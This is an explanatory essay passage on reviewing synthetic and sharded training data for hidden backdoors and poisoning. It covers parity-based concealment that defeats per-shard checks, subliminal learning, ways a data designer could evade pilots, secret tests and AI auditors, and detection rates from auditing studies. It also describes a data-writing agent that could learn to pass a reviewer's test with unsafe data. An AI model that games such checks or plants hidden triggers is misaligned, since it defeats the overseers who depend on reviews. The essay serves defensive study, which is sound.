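About 58% of one Olmo 3 training mix comes from synthetic sources, by the team's own token counts. No comparable figure seems to exist for the whole industry. *Autodata* (2026), from Meta's FAIR laboratory, describes an AI agent that writes training examples, inspects them, measures how well they work and revises its method. The agent can also be trained to produce data that scores better. Meta reports that this improved results further in its own experiments, which covered computer science, law and mathematics, but not safety.

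An agent like this could defeat a review without intending harm. If its score includes the reviewer's test, training will favour any data that passes, including unsafe data that the test wrongly passes. Chen and colleagues suggest using their forecaster this way, to train a generator to write data that the forecaster predicts is safe. But the forecaster was wrong in about three in ten cases, and they haven't tested it on obfuscated datasets. A reviewer who relies on such a generator should keep at least one test out of its training.

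### What parity can conceal

The parity of k fair coin flips is whether the number of heads is odd or even. All k results determine the parity, but any k − 1 of them give no information about it, because the remaining flip is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

Now suppose that each training example has n yes-or-no features, and that the answer depends on the parity of k of them. A reviewer who compares the answer with any smaller group of features will find no relationship. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write each feature as +1 or −1 and let χ_S be the product of the features in a group S. If the features are independent and evenly split, then

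average of χ_S · χ_S′ = 1 if S′ = S, and 0 otherwise

A group with all but one of the right features therefore looks no better than a group with none, so the reviewer can't find the right group one feature at a time. With 1,000 features and k = 5, there are about 8.25 trillion groups to check.

If the answers contain no errors, linear algebra can find the right group quickly, provided that the reviewer knows which features to list. If even a small share of the answers is random, researchers believe that the number of steps in the search grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k.

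Parity can also apply to shards. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 40% of the time when its training set includes an odd number of the shards A, B and C, and never otherwise. Across models trained on random halves of the shards, the average rate is 20% with or without A, and it stays at 20% no matter which of any two shards are included or left out. A datamodel with only single-shard and pair terms would not detect this effect, but trial training on A alone would give a 40% rate.

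Harm that needs all k shards has the opposite pattern, because every smaller set is clean but each shard has some average effect in random halves. If no other shards matter, a harmful combination always shows some effect in at least one of the two kinds of test, but that effect can be very small. For example, when harm at a rate of 40% needs all ten of a set of shards, the average effect of each is only 0.08 percentage points.

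### Training has to learn the pattern too

Parity is also hard for the model to learn. Gradient descent uses averages over training examples, and for a parity those averages contain very little information about which features matter. Computer scientists study this with statistical queries, which are questions about averages that receive slightly inaccurate answers. Barak and colleagues explain that, with a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any network needs at least n^Ω(k) computational steps, where Ω(k) means an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k. If the number of steps were exactly n^k, doubling the number of features, n, would multiply it by 16 for k = 4 and by 1,024 for k = 10.

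But networks can learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four features out of 10, 20 or 30. With at least one learning rate, every kind learned them within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials. The scaling became worse on larger problems.

For most of these networks, the error barely changed for a long time and then fell suddenly. Training had been gradually strengthening the right features, but neither the loss nor the error showed it. A pilot run that stops before the fall would not show the behaviour, even if a slightly longer run with the same settings would produce it.

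### What this rules out for language models

The reply makes a design implausible if it requires the model to learn from scratch a pattern that depends on the parity of many independent features. An ordinary fine-tuning run would probably end long before the model learned that pattern.

It doesn't rule out harmful combinations of a few shards, since the German backdoor needs only two. It also doesn't apply to harm that requires every one of several shards but isn't a parity. In that case, the data can still contain weaker, simpler relationships that gradient descent can follow, even if every smaller set of shards passes its trial run.

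The bound also assumes independent, evenly split features, which text features are not. Barak and colleagues cite studies in which networks learn parities efficiently from other kinds of data. Uneven features can leave traces in smaller groups. These traces might help the reviewer as well as the model, but only if the reviewer looks at the same features.

Pretraining is probably the biggest gap in the argument. A language model already has many useful features when fine-tuning starts. A reviewer may see ninety answers from one person's biography as separate facts, while the model may already associate all of them with one persona. This is an inference from the Hitler experiment, which didn't measure how the model combines the facts. The bound therefore limits only how complicated a pattern can be for the model, so a pattern within the bound can still look more complicated to a reviewer.

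### Splitting the data after submission

A designer who delivers data in shards decides which examples the reviewer tests together. The reviewer can prevent this by pooling the examples after submission and dividing them at random.

In the German experiment, for example, each random half of the pooled data would contain both poisoned and clean lists. The earlier regression estimates for smaller samples suggest that either half would probably reveal the backdoor but a random tenth might not, so the parts need to be large.

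Training on two random halves of the data takes about as much compute as training once on the full mixture, so a reviewer who has to judge only that fixed mixture should usually train on all of it instead. This is the strongest objection to random splits, which are more useful when developers may later use other mixtures. The covering designs described earlier also depend on secrecy, so the reviewer should draw them after the data arrives.

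Choosing halves at random doesn't help much against large combinations. As calculated earlier, 100 random halves would probably never include ten particular shards together, so a designer doesn't need to know which halves the reviewer will draw to evade the test.

### Tests that the designer hasn't seen

If the reviewer keeps the test questions secret, a designer can't check a draft against the real test or prepare good answers to it. But the reviewer then has to write new questions for each review, since old ones may leak. Verdicts also reveal information about the test. Designers who can resubmit without limit can keep changing the data until it passes, so the reviewer should limit resubmissions.

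The main weakness is that the designer may also keep the trigger secret. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested models deliberately fine-tuned to be harmful. An AI auditor that could only run a standard test of 330 harmful requests detected 19.4% of these models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Many of the models seemed fairly safe unless the prompts resembled their training data. Previously unseen questions of the same general kind would probably miss many of these models too.

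An automated search can cover more prompts than a fixed test. SURF, the tool from Murray and colleagues, combines up to five features, such as "the query is in Russian", into a new prompt, scores the model's answer, and reuses the features that led to the worst answers. A typical run has 15 parallel searches, each with 20 rounds of 360 prompts, for a total of 108,000 prompts. Murray and colleagues took the features from Tülu 3's training questions, and a reviewer could take them from the union under review. But the search improves by following partial successes, so it may miss a behaviour that appears only with one exact name. The reviewer also has to describe the kind of failure to look for.

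### Piloting the exact union

The reviewer should freeze the files, their proportions and the processing code before the pilot, then check that the main run uses the same ones. Otherwise a designer could get a poisoned shard approved and supply matching clean data later.

A pilot requires at least one training run, and any change to the data requires another, even if the developer only removes a source. The strongest objection is that a designer who knows the pilot's size can choose an effect that appears only in a larger model or a longer run. The reviewer can keep the pilot's settings secret, but the designer will still know that it uses less compute than the main run.

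### Standardising the sources

Clarke and colleagues have suggested removing or standardising whatever identifies a source, such as its templates or a tag naming the model that wrote the data, but they have not tested this. Without a consistent difference between poisoned and clean prompts, the model would have no trigger to associate with the trait. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which removing the names eliminated the German backdoor, but the team knew which feature to remove.

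Standardising templates takes little compute and could prevent accidents like the one with LaTeX. But sources differ in other ways that are hard to remove. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was still 95.1% after they removed punctuation and formatting, and 88.9% after they also shuffled the words.

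These results are less damaging than they look, because the classifier identified answers, and a trigger is a feature of the prompt. Standardising the prompts might be enough, even if the answers remain recognisable. The objection is stronger when an AI system also writes the prompts, or when earlier answers in a conversation become part of the next prompt.

Some differences between sources are also intentional. Standardising an inoculation prompt, for example, would remove the protection along with the possible trigger.

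### Rewriting the data independently

The reviewer could have another language model reword every example, so that the designer no longer controls the exact text. If the rewriting model comes from a different family, this might disrupt subliminal learning, which requires a shared starting model. But a list of numbers has no wording to change, so the reviewer would have to replace the numbers and would then be writing new data.

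Rewriting may also preserve too much of the original. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers, a classifier could still identify the source 91.4% of the time. Accuracy was 91.8% after translation into Chinese, but summarising each answer in one paragraph lowered it to 58.1%. The study used models from 2024 and measured recognisability, not harm. Still, if the harm comes from what the examples mean, as with facts from a biography, a faithful paraphrase will preserve it.

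Rewriting requires generating the whole dataset again, which may be reasonable for a small fine-tuning set but not for trillions of pretraining tokens. The rewriting model may also introduce its own traits. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on answers from two other models, and a classifier could tell the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. A reviewer who uses the same model to rewrite every shard therefore has to trust that model with the whole combined dataset.

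### Auditing the trained model

An audit after training can examine the data and the model together. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as an auditor that could read the fine-tuning data and question both the original and fine-tuned models. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones. Basic content moderation had failed to detect the harmful training sets.

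The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that exceeded the alarm threshold, for three false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a safety test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
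| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits using data and questions, reviewed by a final auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The adapted test did much better than the standard one because the auditor could use the data to work out which cues to try. This supports the earlier advice to test a pilot with cues from each shard.

The highest detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, 56.2%, is fragile. Each setup had only 100 audits of benign models, so 1% means one false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid it, detection falls to 6.2%. The version with ten audits is more convincing because its detection rate was 49.4% with no false alarms.

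With all the tools, the auditor detected each of the eight harmful models at least once. It did worst on the model trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher, the case closest to the German experiment. Egler and colleagues didn't train models on parts of the datasets separately, so the results don't show how well an audit detects harm that comes only from a combination.

A basic audit cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning run cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would presumably cost somewhat more than $10. Detection also varied by auditor. Given only the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 had a detection rate of 16.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but designers can use newer models too.

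The strongest objection is that the audits miss too many attacks. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still often evade their auditor. Even a low false-alarm rate is also a problem when harmful submissions are rare. If one in 1,000 submissions is harmful, and an auditor detects 56.2% of harmful submissions and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones, only about one in 19 of the submissions it flags will be harmful. Some of the false alarms may still deserve attention, because benign fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safeguards.

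An audit also needs a trained model, so before the main run the reviewer can audit only a pilot model. The auditor can't find a behaviour that the pilot never learned.
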